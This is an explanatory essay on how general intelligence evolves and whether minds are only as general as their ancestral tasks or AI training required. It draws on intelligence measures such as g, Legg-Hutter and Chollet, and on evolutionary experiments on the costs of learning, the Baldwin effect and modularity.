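# Why General Intelligence Evolves, and Whether Minds Are Only as General as Their Tasks Require

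## What does it mean for a mind to be general, or only minimally general?

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and solve many different kinds of problems, including kinds that neither inheritance nor training prepared the learner for. Biologists, psychologists and AI researchers often mean different things by the phrase. Humans are the usual example. A beaver builds dams by inherited behaviour, without working out a design from the strength of timber and the pressure of water. Humans inherit no such behaviour, but a person can learn enough about materials and rivers to design a dam, and could instead have learned law or the violin.

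Natural selection produced both animals, and it favours only what helps an organism reproduce. Calculus did not exist for early humans, so being good at it could not have helped them leave more descendants. Minimal generality is the claim that a mind formed by selection or training is no more general than the tasks that formed it required. Excess generality, meaning ability in domains that played no part in that selection or training, seems to count against this claim. Whether the two conflict depends on what "general" and "required" mean, and both words need clearer definitions before anyone can test the claim.

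### Domains, modules and general mechanisms

A domain is a class of problems that share structure, such as finding food, judging rivals or playing chess. A module is a mental process specialised for one domain, usually with inherited content. The beaver's dam-building seems to be an example. A domain-general mechanism is a single mental process that works on problems from many domains, as would a memory system that stores faces, routes and debts equally well.

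The weak point in these definitions is the phrase "share structure". Wheeler and Atkinson's *Domains, Brains and Evolution* finds five meanings in a definition of "domain" that its proponents considered fairly uncontroversial: the information that goes into a mental process, the process itself, the representation that comes out, the resulting behaviour, and the problem that the behaviour solves. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's influential usage is close to the first of these. He calls a mechanism specialised if only a restricted class of stimuli, such as faces or speech sounds, can switch it on.

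Wheeler and Atkinson propose that a domain is an adaptive problem (a recurring condition that affected the reproductive success of an organism's ancestors) or a set of suitably related adaptive problems. Choosing a mate and understanding speech both qualify. This definition at least ties domains to something in the world, but it depends heavily on the phrase "suitably related", because without it any arbitrary bundle of problems would count as a domain. They admit that they have no easy way to define the phrase, and they end up doubting that a robust line between domain-specific and domain-general features exists in many evolutionary cases.

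Their definition also leaves chess and calculus without a domain, since neither was ever an adaptive problem. The looser definition covers them but is still vague, and that can decide an argument. Suppose one mental process guides an ape to both fruit and water. The process is somewhat general if fruit and water count as two domains, but it is a module if they both belong to a single domain of foraging. A defender of minimal generality could even call "solving unfamiliar problems" an ancestral domain. Rocketry would then fall inside it, and no discovery could count against the claim. Any useful test has to fix the list of domains before anyone looks at the results.

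Generality comes in degrees. In Wheeler and Atkinson's example, a desktop computer is more general than a pocket calculator, which is more general than an abacus. A mechanism is also distinct from the information it uses. A general learning process could use inherited, highly specific information about snakes or faces, so evidence that humans are born with specialised knowledge does not by itself show that they think with specialised mechanisms.

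The phrase "domain-general" is also ambiguous. In *Domains of generality*, a commentary on a proposal about how general intelligence evolved, Buskell and Halina found that the proposal used the phrase for plasticity, lack of modular structure, learning and reasoning. Each probably needs its own evolutionary explanation. Plasticity, the ability of one organism to develop or behave differently in different conditions, is ancient and demands little of an organism; even bryozoans, which are tiny colonial animals, have it. Reasoning with representations that are not tied to any one response is much more demanding, so explaining how plasticity evolved does little to explain how a species came to design dams.

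### Four things called general intelligence

Much confusion comes from running together four things:

- a domain-general mechanism inside a single mind;
- g, the statistical factor that summarises positive correlations between individuals' scores on different mental tests;
- G, the corresponding factor for differences between species;
- breadth of performance, meaning the range of domains in which a mind does well, by whatever means.

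The factor g goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), he observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. He proposed that each score reflects something common to all the tests plus something specific to that test. If so, the correlations between tests should form a particular pattern, which the table below shows in pure form with invented numbers. The table assumes that a single common factor correlates with vocabulary at 0.9, arithmetic at 0.8, puzzles at 0.7 and telling musical pitches apart at 0.6, and that the tests have nothing else in common.

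| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | – | 0.42 |
| Pitch | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | – |

Each entry is the product of the two tests' correlations with the common factor. For vocabulary and arithmetic, that is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The columns are therefore proportional, so vocabulary's correlation is 1.125 times arithmetic's both with puzzles (0.63 against 0.56) and with pitch. Spearman reasoned in the opposite direction, inferring a common factor from a table with roughly this pattern.

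In Spearman's data, marks in French and English correlated at 0.67. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so English marks accounted for about 45% of the variation in French marks, not 67%.

A factor of this kind describes how members of a group differ, and it need not correspond to any single mechanism. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson challenged Spearman's inference in 1916. If the mind has many small, independent abilities and every test draws on a large sample of them, scores will correlate positively even if there is no central ability. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, makes a related point by analogy with physical fitness. If a crowd of people took tests of running, swimming and throwing, their results would correlate, and a statistician could extract a "physical g". That would not mean the human body can cope with any physical task, such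 as one on the seabed or on Venus.

People can also have general minds without their test scores showing a g factor, and this case matters more for the evolutionary question. Test designers drop items that everybody passes, because those items don't distinguish one person from another. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, point out that this practice suits the study of differences within a population but not the study of generality. If everyone in a population were identical and able to learn any trade, their scores would not vary, so there would be no g to find, even though each person had a very general mind. For the same reason, whatever lets nearly all humans learn a language contributes almost nothing to g.

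G describes differences between species, so it comes closer to the contrast between humans and beavers. It summarises any tendency for species that do well on one kind of problem to do well on others. But it describes only a sample of species, and animal studies tend to cover few species and few tasks. Neither factor measures how many domains a particular mind can handle. That requires a definition that applies to a single agent.

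### Two definitions for a single mind

The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

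The symbols mean the following.

- π is the agent: any rule that takes the history of observations, rewards and actions so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment. It responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and what it rewards defines the goal.
- E is the set of all environments whose behaviour, including any element of chance, a computer could in principle describe, and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
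- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- Υ(π), the weighted sum, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) determines how much each environment counts. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. The weights have to be unequal because E is infinite, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter justify this particular weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same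 four numbers and gives 58.

Legg and Hutter's most telling comparison is between Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, and a very crude learner. The learner keeps a table of which action has tended to bring reward after each observation, takes the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Deep Blue can only play chess, which adds little to the sum because it is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. The learner would be hopeless at chess, but it picks up simple regularities in a huge number of environments, so they conclude that it has the higher universal intelligence.

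That ranking rests on informal argument, because K is not computable and so nobody can calculate the scores. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. The choice of weights can also be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the mathematics.

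For evolution, the weights are the most important part of Υ, because natural selection uses different ones. A problem mattered to an ancestor according to how often it came up and how much reproduction depended on it, regardless of the length of its shortest description. A creature can therefore be superbly adapted and have a low Υ. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring measured intelligence, bacteria might rank as the most intelligent organisms.

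Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objects to measuring intelligence by performance, because designers can produce skill at any known task by building in the answers or supplying unlimited practice. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how well a system turns what it starts with and what it experiences into new skills. The definition uses four terms. Scope is the range of tasks considered. Priors are what the system has before it starts learning, and experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is, roughly, how far the test situations differ from that practice. If two systems have similar priors and get similar practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

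On this definition, even an excellent dam is poor evidence of a beaver's intelligence, because the beaver was born with the skill. Chollet similarly credits the intelligence in a chess program's play to its engineers. He uses "developer-aware generalization" for the ability to handle situations that neither a system nor its developer has encountered. His human example is people handling situations that no one met during our evolutionary history, which is excess generality, though he doesn't call it that.

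An agent with a vast stock of ready-made skills could score well on Legg and Hutter's measure and badly on Chollet's. Chollet's has an advantage for studying what selection or training put into a mind, because it separates what the mind inherited from what it learned, though someone still has to choose the scope of tasks.

### Breadth and level

A mind's breadth is how many domains it can handle, and its level is how well it handles them. Humans have a lot of both compared with other animals, so it is easy to treat breadth and level as one quantity.

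Two agents can have the same average score even though only one of them has a blind spot. *I.G.* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018), a set of research notes, gives the example of one agent that scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on each of five tasks and another that scores 1 on four of them and 0 on the fifth. Both average 0.8. Even scores are not a good test of generality either, because any agent will do worse on hard tasks than on easy ones. The notes instead propose testing whether an agent solves every task up to some level of difficulty, an approach that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed further in 2021.

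Let ψ(h) be the share of problems of difficulty h that an agent solves. Its capability Ψ is the area under the curve of ψ(h). Let m be the area under h·ψ(h), which weights each success by its difficulty. The agent's spread is √(2m − Ψ²), and its generality is 1 divided by the spread. An agent that solves every problem up to difficulty 4 and nothing harder has a capability of 4 and an m of 8. Its spread is √(16 − 16) = 0, so its generality is infinite. A patchier agent that solves half the problems at every difficulty up to 8 and nothing harder also has a capability of 4, but its m is 16. Its spread is √(32 − 16) = 4, so its generality is 1/4.

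A third agent that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond it is a quarter as capable as either of the other two, but as general as an agent can be. The mathematics therefore allows a mind to be weak but broad. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest the example of a generic assistant that can do a wide range of simple things and nothing else. Legg and Hutter's table-keeping learner is a crude example that is easy to program.

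Some evidence suggests that generality and capability can also separate in practice. On 25 letter-series puzzles, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that a human had higher generality but lower capability than a computer program. Because the comparison used only one kind of puzzle, it shows even performance across difficulties rather than breadth across domains, and the result depends on how one measures difficulty. Still, it is enough reason not to infer that a broad mind is as good as a human. Human breadth evolved in a primate that already had excellent vision, deft hands and a talent for outwitting rivals. A differently built mind might have the breadth without those advantages, and be clumsy at nearly everything it could learn.

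### Three versions of minimal generality

With these distinctions in hand, minimal generality splits into three claims that people often treat as one. They can be true or false independently.

The ancestral version holds that selection produces only as much generality as was useful enough in ancestral tasks to justify the resources it required. Brain tissue uses energy and learning takes time, so breadth that used these resources without any benefit should not have spread or lasted. Humans can still do things their ancestors never did, such as play the piano. If the mechanism that needed the fewest resources to track prey, make tools and manage alliances could also learn algebra, then that ability required nothing extra and is consistent with the ancestral version. Chollet similarly describes human minds as applicable to far more than the tasks that shaped them, but still highly specialised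 relative to all conceivable problems.

Breadth that used many resources but gave a species' ancestors no benefit would count against the claim that minds are only as general as their tasks require. The clearest case would be a species that kept a resource-intensive, flexible learning system over many generations in a narrow and stable way of life, when a fixed routine that used fewer resources could have evolved instead. That last condition is hard to establish because selection can only modify what already exists, so the fixed routine may never have been possible.

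The threshold version concerns the level of general ability more than its breadth. Suppose a species can start to accumulate technology once its general ability reaches some threshold. Selection usually raises ability in small steps, and technology builds up much faster, so the first species to cross the threshold should still be just past it when it builds cities. Humans would then be close to the least capable species that could have built a civilisation.

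Evidence that human ancestors far overshot the threshold would count against this. A single genetic change might have carried them well beyond it in one step. Or they might have crossed it long before technology took off, while selection kept raising their ability for other reasons, such as competition with one another. In the second case, the ancestral version could be true and the threshold version false, because competition would have favored more ability than technology needed. Anyone testing the claim also has to locate the threshold independently of where humans are, or humans will be "just past it" by definition.

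In the training version of the idea, a trained AI is as general as its training required. Chess is the standard example in its favour. In 1973 Allen Newell, a founder of AI, listed the abilities that human players use in chess, including planning, several kinds of learning and redefining a situation. According to Chollet, researchers assumed that a machine would need such abilities too, but Deep Blue won through massive search, without most of them. Chollet concludes that "there is no clear path from the specific to the general", because both human engineering and automated training will take any shortcut that satisfies the objective.

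If a system trained on a known set of tasks then learned unrelated ones much faster than an untrained copy, even though a narrow solution would have earned the same reward in training, that would be evidence that it is more general than its training required. The test fails without a known set of tasks. Training a model on a large share of everything people have written covers most of the domains they write about, so the model's breadth might be no more than its training required.

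The ancestral version also has support that the training version lacks, because an animal needs extra food every day to maintain spare mental capacity. A network of fixed size may keep an unneeded ability with almost no penalty, unless its designers add one for complexity. If the need for extra food keeps evolved minds narrow, the case for minimal generality in animals depends on how much extra food they need and how much they gain from flexible learning.

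## When does flexible learning pay better than fixed instinct?

An animal with the right instinct acts correctly the first time, while a learner has to find out what works and may eat something poisonous along the way. Learning also needs nerve tissue and energy, so it should evolve only where its advantage over instinct outweighs both these demands and the harm from mistakes. Biologists have studied this balance with mathematical models and by breeding insects and fish in the laboratory.

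### Change between generations and change within a lifetime

In 1991 the behavioural ecologist David Stephens published a model showing that whether evolution favours learning or instinct depends on when the world changes, not only on whether it changes. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, summarise his conclusion that learning has its advantage where events change between generations but are regular within a generation.

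An animal might live among red and blue berries, where at any time one colour is nourishing and the other is poisonous. There are four possible combinations.

- Red is safe in every generation and throughout life. An inherited taste for red is right from the first meal, and a learner only reaches the same behaviour after some bad meals. Instinct wins.
- The safe colour changes unpredictably between generations but stays the same throughout each animal's life. An inherited taste is now right about half the time, while one bad meal can teach a learner what to eat for the rest of its life. Learning wins.
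- The safe colour changes at random between generations and also from day to day. Yesterday's meal is no guide to today's, so a learner does no better than an animal that guesses, and it still has to feed its larger brain.
- The safe colour changes at random from day to day, but red is safe on 70% of days in every generation. An inherited taste for red is right 70% of the time. A learner that eats whatever was safe yesterday is right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and one that keeps a careful tally will at best work its way up to 70%. Instinct wins again.

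So learning wins in only one of the four cases, even though three of them involve change.

Real environments fall between these extremes. *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), a doctoral thesis that Stephens supervised, describes them with two quantities. Fixity is how consistently the same action is best across generations, and reliability is how well an animal's own experience indicates the best action. In the simplest case, an instinct is right as often as fixity allows and a learner is right as often as reliability allows. Suppose red is safe in nine generations out of ten and a first taste identifies the safe colour 80% of the time. An instinct to eat red is then right 90% of the time and a learner 80%, so instinct does better even though the world changes and learning works. If red is safe in only six generations out of ten, the instinct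 is right 60% of the time, and the learner does better provided that the extra 20 percentage points outweigh the drawbacks of learning.

Dunlap-Lehtilä tested the idea on fruit flies, which breed fast enough for her to control what their ancestors experienced. She varied fixity and reliability across populations for 30 generations. As the theory predicts, whether a population evolved to learn depended on the combination of the two.

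In her second experiment, she varied for 40 generations how reliable smells were as a guide and, separately, how reliable colours were. Flies from populations in which smell had been reliable learned better about smells than about colours, and the opposite was true where colour had been reliable. Dunlap and Stephens (2014), in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, call this kind of bias "prepared learning" and offer a mathematical model of why it evolves. Selection had made learning itself somewhat specialised in these flies, although learning is often treated as the general alternative to specialised instinct.

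These experiments matter because field evidence is hard to interpret. Nobody knows exactly how fast a wild animal's ancestral environment changed. In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) note that theorists mean quite different things by "change", but find a consensus that its predictability and timescale play a crucial part in when learning evolves.

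### What learning and brain tissue cost

If learning had no drawbacks, every animal might as well be good at it. The best evidence that it has some comes from fruit flies that Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki bred at the University of Fribourg. *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (2002) describes populations that spent 51 generations in conditions designed to favour learning. The flies could lay eggs on an orange or a pineapple jelly, one of which contained quinine, a bitter substance that they avoid. Several hours later they were given both jellies again, without quinine. Selection favoured flies that remembered which smell had gone with the bitter taste and laid their eggs on the other jelly. Within 20 generations, these "high-learning" lines learned faster and remembered for longer than control lines.

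Improved learning ability put the flies at a disadvantage even when they weren't using it. In *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (2003), Mery and Kawecki found that larvae from the high-learning lines had become worse competitors than larvae from the control lines.

High-learning flies also laid fewer eggs when they had to use their ability. *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2004) compared five high-learning lines with five control lines, using two cages from each line and 50 males and 50 females per cage. Flies in one cage had a daily lesson for 24 days, which used quinine to teach them to avoid pineapple one day and orange the next. Flies in the other cage had the same food and handling but no quinine. From about the twelfth day, high-learning flies that had lessons laid progressively fewer eggs than their untaught relatives. Control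 flies, which showed no detectable learning, laid as many eggs with quinine as without it, so quinine or general stress is unlikely to have caused the decline. Survival didn't differ between the cages, with about 70% of the flies in each still alive at the end.

The experiment doesn't establish why learning put the flies at a disadvantage. Mery and Kawecki suggest that storing and processing information used energy, or that contradictory memories accumulated and disrupted the flies' decisions about where to lay. The second problem might mostly disappear if what the flies learned stayed true for longer than a day. The flies were also short of food, which tends to reveal disadvantages that well-fed animals can compensate for.

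Breeding animals for traits other than learning can also make them worse at learning. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning about smells when young, although the difference disappeared with age. They call the trade-off symmetrical because flies bred for better learning also lived shorter lives.

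But good learning does not always have such large drawbacks. *What are the costs of learning?* describes a study of *Nasonia vitripennis*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs on other insects. Within ten generations of selection, the wasps readily formed associations with rewards, yet their brains were no larger than those of control wasps, and the researchers found only modest trade-offs. The drawbacks of learning therefore vary, probably with the species, the kind of learning and how much unused capacity the animal had at the start.

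A larger brain is a more direct investment, and researchers at Uppsala University measured its effects in guppies. They began with three groups of 75 pairs and let each pair produce at least two broods. They then killed the parents, because a guppy's brain can't be weighed without dissecting the fish, as *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* explains. They ranked the parents by how their brain weight compared with what their body length would predict. From each group, they bred a large-brained line from the offspring of the top quarter and a small-brained line from the offspring of the bottom quarter. The lines differed in relative brain size by 9% after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, and by 13.6% in the fourth generation, according to *On the role of body size,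 brain size, and eye size*.

The larger-brained females did better in a learning task, but large-brained fish also had smaller guts and produced fewer offspring. Biologists Healy and Rowe questioned whether the results showed that larger brains make better learners. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended that interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). Even if that interpretation is right, success in one task is weak evidence of more general intelligence. The benefit of a larger brain also depends on how the animal lives. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that large-brained females survived better among predators than small-brained females, while males got no such advantage.

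The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. An organ that uses so much energy needed to provide a large and steady benefit while it was evolving. Whether that benefit implies a broad mind or a narrow one depends on how the energy use is divided up.

### One fixed cost or a cost for every domain

As an invented example, suppose each instinct requires 3 units of energy and covers one domain. A general learner requires 12 units once for its basic machinery, plus 1 unit for each domain in which it has to practise.

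| Domains | Separate instincts | General learner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 6 | 18 | 18 |
| 7 | 21 | 19 |
| 8 | 24 | 20 |

A learner uses more energy than fixed instincts in a life with four domains, the same amount with six, and less with seven or more. Suppose a species with seven domains meets an eighth that none of its ancestors faced. No instinct for it exists, and one would take many generations to evolve. A learner can handle it immediately, using 1 more unit of energy. Selection favored the learning machinery because it saved energy across the first seven domains, and the ability to handle an eighth came with it.

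The result changes if each domain the learner adds needs more resources than the last. This could happen if memories interfere with one another, or if each new kind of problem needs its own brain tissue. Suppose the first domain needs 1 unit, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, on top of the original 12. Suppose too that the right behaviour changes every generation, so that instincts are no use, and that handling a domain brings the animal food worth 6.5 units. The sixth domain needs 6 units, so it is still worth adding. The seventh needs 7 and brings in only 6.5, so a learner that handled it too would leave fewer descendants, and selection stops at six. Learning is still worthwhile overall, since the six domains bring in 39 units and the learner uses 33.

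Minimal generality therefore depends on whether a species needs more resources for each new domain it can handle, or needs most of them at the start to develop a general learner. In the first case, its abilities should closely match its ancestors' problems. In the second, the ancestral version of the claim can still be true, but it isn't very informative, because ancestral problems would explain why the species has a general learner without setting much of a limit on what that learner can do.

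The fly experiments offer some evidence both that learning evolves one domain at a time and that different kinds of learning share machinery. The flies that learned well about smells but less well about colours, or the reverse, look like animals that acquired learning ability one domain at a time. Energy use may not be the reason. Where colours are unreliable, a fly that learns from them will often make the wrong choice, so selection can work against that kind of learning even if it uses no extra energy. But Mery and Kawecki mention that their high-learning flies had also become better at several tasks they hadn't been selected for, as one would expect if some of the machinery is shared. They gave no details because the data were unpublished, and laboratory tasks for fruit flies are probably much more similar to one another than hunting is to algebra.

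Learning in several domains probably takes a mixture of shared and separate resources. An animal can use the same memory for many purposes and still need separate eyes, ears and hours of practice. For any species, it would be useful to know how quickly the resources needed for another domain increase, but nobody has yet measured this across a wide range of domains in any animal.

### How learning can turn into instinct

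Learning can also help instincts evolve. In 1896 the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed how this could happen without offspring inheriting what their parents had learned. Animals that can learn a useful behaviour survive and reproduce. Some of their descendants happen to be born with part of the behaviour, so they learn the rest sooner and do better still. Over many generations the whole behaviour may become inborn, a process now called the Baldwin effect.

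Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated this with a computer simulation in their 1987 paper, *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. Each simulated organism had 20 switches, and only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations benefited it. An organism with 19 switches right was no better off than one with none right, so selection could not favor organisms that were close to the good combination. A population of 1,000 organisms with fixed switches would produce that combination about once in a thousand generations, and mating would usually break it up in the next generation.

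Hinton and Nowlan gave the organisms a way to learn. Each gene could set its switch correctly, set it wrongly or leave it open. At the start about a quarter of the genes were right, a quarter were wrong and half were open. During its life an organism made up to 1,000 attempts, setting its open switches at random each time, and stopped if it found the good combination. Its chance of becoming a parent was proportional to

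1 + 19n/1,000

where n is the number of attempts it had left when it succeeded. An organism that never succeeded scored 1. One born with all 20 switches right scored 20.

An organism with ten switches right and ten open has only 1,024 combinations to try, so 1,000 random attempts give it about a 62% chance of success. An organism with even one wrong switch can never succeed. Organisms with no wrong switches and few enough open ones are rare, but under these rules a random population of 1,000 should produce a successful learner about once every two generations. That organism then has far more offspring than the others. Learning lets selection favor partial solutions as well as the complete one, because every additional switch that is right from birth shortens the search.

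The wrong settings soon became very rare in the simulation and the right ones became common, but many switches stayed open to learning. An organism with three open switches needs about eight attempts, so it scores roughly 19.85 out of a possible 20. Making those switches inborn would barely raise its score, so the selection pressure to do so is weak. The pressure would be much stronger if each attempt carried a risk of poisoning or used scarce food.

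The simulation shows that the process can work, but not how often it happens in nature. The good combination never changed, and in Stephens's model instinct does better than learning under that condition. If the combination had changed every few generations, genes that fixed a switch would have become a handicap and open switches an advantage. The problem was also unusually favourable to learning, because evolution alone had no gradual route to the solution. Where such a route exists, learning can slow genetic change. If every animal eventually learns the right behaviour, those with good instincts and those with poor ones leave similar numbers of offspring, so selection for good instincts is weak.

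In fruit flies, the opportunity to learn sped up the evolution of an inborn preference for a fruit in some conditions and slowed it down in others. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference* (2004), Mery and Kawecki selected some populations to lay eggs on orange and others to lay them on pineapple. Half of the populations could also learn from a bitter taste which fruit to avoid.

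The Baldwin effect makes it harder to tell from an animal's present abilities how they evolved. A skill that looks like a specialised instinct may have begun as something a flexible ancestor learned. The effect also tends to narrow minds in a stable world, because less demanding inborn behaviour can replace learning that is no longer needed. A species stays flexible over evolutionary time only if it keeps facing problems that inborn behaviour can't solve.

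### Large brains in unfamiliar conditions

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, large brains help animals survive novel or unpredictable conditions by letting them invent new behaviour when the old behaviour stops working, and this benefit is large enough to outweigh the drawbacks of a big brain. If so, selection might favour general intelligence directly, without building it up from solutions to particular problems.

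Much of the evidence comes from birds. In 2007 the ecologist Daniel Sol and colleagues reported that bird species with relatively large brains have lower death rates in nature. The hypothesis predicts this, but long life could instead favor large brains, because a species that already lives long for other reasons has more time to grow a large brain and to benefit from what it learns.

Records of innovation test the proposed mechanism more directly. Biologists count an innovation when someone reports an animal doing something new, as when blue tits near Southampton began opening milk bottles in 1921 to drink the cream. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates* (Lefebvre, 2013) reviews more than 2,300 such cases in birds, along with similar records for primates. Groups with larger brains for their body size tend to have more innovations, even after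 researchers correct for differences in how much people watch each species. Large-brained and innovative groups have also been more successful at colonising new areas. Colonisation is a better test than ordinary survival because an animal in a new region is bound to meet unfamiliar food and dangers.

Brain size is only weakly related to innovation and cognition. Among bird families, relative brain size explained only 13.4% of the variation in the diversity of technical innovations. In primates, brain size explained 13–18% of the variation in the measures of cognition after accounting for relatedness between species. Lefebvre concludes that a large brain may be necessary for innovation but not sufficient. The predictability of food also matters, as does boldness, since a timid bird with a large brain may never approach an unfamiliar source of food.

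Octopuses are hard for several theories to explain. Some biologists object to the buffer hypothesis because they think large brains can only evolve in animals with slow lives and good chances of survival, which rules out species that predators kill in large numbers whatever they do. Most octopuses live short lives among many predators, and nearly all of their thousands of young die. Yet they have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates, use tools, play and can recognise individual people. Most are solitary except when mating, so theories that rely on social life or culture can't easily explain their intelligence.

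The octopus is good evidence that neither a long life nor living in groups is necessary for flexible behaviour. It is weaker evidence for the buffer hypothesis. Supporting that hypothesis would require showing that larger-brained octopus species cope better with new conditions, or that their ancestors faced more of them. Some of an octopus's nervous system may also exist to control its eight boneless arms. A short life also limits how much an octopus can gain from learning, since the benefits have to come within months. Learning could still help that quickly, because an octopus hunts varied prey and has to hide every day.

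The buffer hypothesis plausibly explains one benefit of large brains, and evidence on survival, innovation and colonisation supports it. But this benefit hasn't yet been shown to be the main reason large brains evolved. Coping with a new food or predator also doesn't require anything close to the generality of human thought.

### Intelligence and extinction

Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence may help individuals for thousands of generations and still be bad for the species in the long run, and on that basis he questions the value of building artificial general intelligence. He proposes judging biological strategies by how long a lineage lasts, because measuring success by technology or control of the environment favours humans from the start. Cyanobacteria have existed for around 3 billion years and horseshoe crabs for more than 450 million, while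 *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 and already faces dangers of its own making. Klotz also argues that mass extinctions have not favoured cognitively sophisticated species.

He is right that present dominance is weak evidence of long-term survival, and his claim that general intelligence is wasteful in a stable environment agrees with Stephens's model. But his comparison of ages is unfair. Horseshoe crabs and sharks are groups in which many species have appeared and died out, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. A fairer comparison would set horseshoe crabs against primates or mammals, or humans against one species of crab. Humans also haven't died out, so 300,000 years is only their age so far. And the long-lived groups were picked because they survived. Almost all extinct species also lacked general intelligence, so lacking it can't be much protection.

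The record of mass extinctions can't settle the matter either. The last of the five great ones happened about 66 million years ago, long before any species had a mind like ours, so the record can show at most whether modest differences in intelligence helped. Klotz's strongest point is that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates threats to its own species' survival. Nuclear weapons make this a serious possibility, but the evidence comes from a single species that hasn't gone extinct, and the same intelligence could protect it from dangers such as asteroids.

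Even if Klotz is right, that would not refute the cost-benefit account of how general intelligence evolved. Natural selection acts mostly on differences in reproduction among individuals alive at the same time, so a disaster thousands of generations in the future can't affect it now. If cleverer individuals left more descendants than their neighbours, cleverness would spread, even if it eventually harmed the species.

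## How could selection build a mechanism for problems that never recurred?

A mutation that makes an animal cleverer spreads only if cleverness keeps helping over many generations. It is easy to see how an ability such as avoiding snakes could spread, because snakes were dangerous to every generation. It is harder to see how selection could favor the ability to solve problems that nobody has met before. Cosmides and Tooby (2002), in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, ask how evolution could have produced such an ability. Leda Cosmides, a psychologist, and John Tooby, an anthropologist, helped found evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. Their puzzle rests on three premises.

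1. Selection builds complex mechanisms only for problems that recur over many generations.
2. Novel problems do not recur.
3. Anything that solves novel problems well must be a complex mechanism that selection built for that purpose.

If all three are true, no species should be good at solving novel problems. Humans are, so at least one premise must be false.

The first premise follows from how slowly selection works. Suppose a mutation helps a few people survive one freak flood. Once the water goes down, the mutation gives them no further advantage and may well die out by chance. A complex mechanism needs many mutations, and each has to spread through the population because of some lasting benefit. The second premise looks true by definition.

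Third, the ability to solve new problems could be a by-product of mechanisms that evolved for old ones. As an analogy, Cosmides and Tooby note in *Origins of domain specificity* (1994) that a toaster is heavy enough to hold down paper, although nobody designed it as a paperweight.

### The case for many specialised modules

Cosmides and Tooby think the human mind contains hundreds or even thousands of modules, a view known as massive modularity. On this view, selection built each module for a recurring problem, such as choosing food, finding a mate or detecting cheats. They accept that some mental mechanisms may be general, but argue that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive.

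A learner has to know when it has made a mistake, and what counts as one depends on the domain. For a woman gathering roots, it is a mistake to eat a poisonous one, to let her brother starve when she shares them, or to keep trading with someone who never gives anything back. No single sensation accompanies all three. The rule "leave as many descendants as possible" would count them all as mistakes, but she can't observe how one meal affects the number of her descendants.

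Other people couldn't reliably teach her either. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection favours helping a relative when

C < rB

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative, and r is how closely they are related (½ for full siblings). Suppose a root is worth 4 units of reproductive success to the woman. Selection favours giving it to her brother only if it is worth more than 8 units to him. But it also favours brothers who press for the root whenever it is worth more than 2 units to them, and mothers who insist on sharing whenever it is worth more than 4. The people best placed to advise her would push her to give too much. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that she must inherit the right tendency, because neither experience nor advice could supply it.

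Their next argument concerns combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gains steps. A forager who can choose among ten actions every hour has 100 million possible plans for an eight-hour day. If inherited preferences leave only three actions each hour, 6,561 plans remain.

The frame problem is the difficulty of working out which facts are relevant without examining all of them. A forager who feels sick in the evening could blame the berries she ate, the cousin she walked with or the colour of the sky. People and rats tend to blame food over other possible causes, especially unfamiliar food they ate recently.

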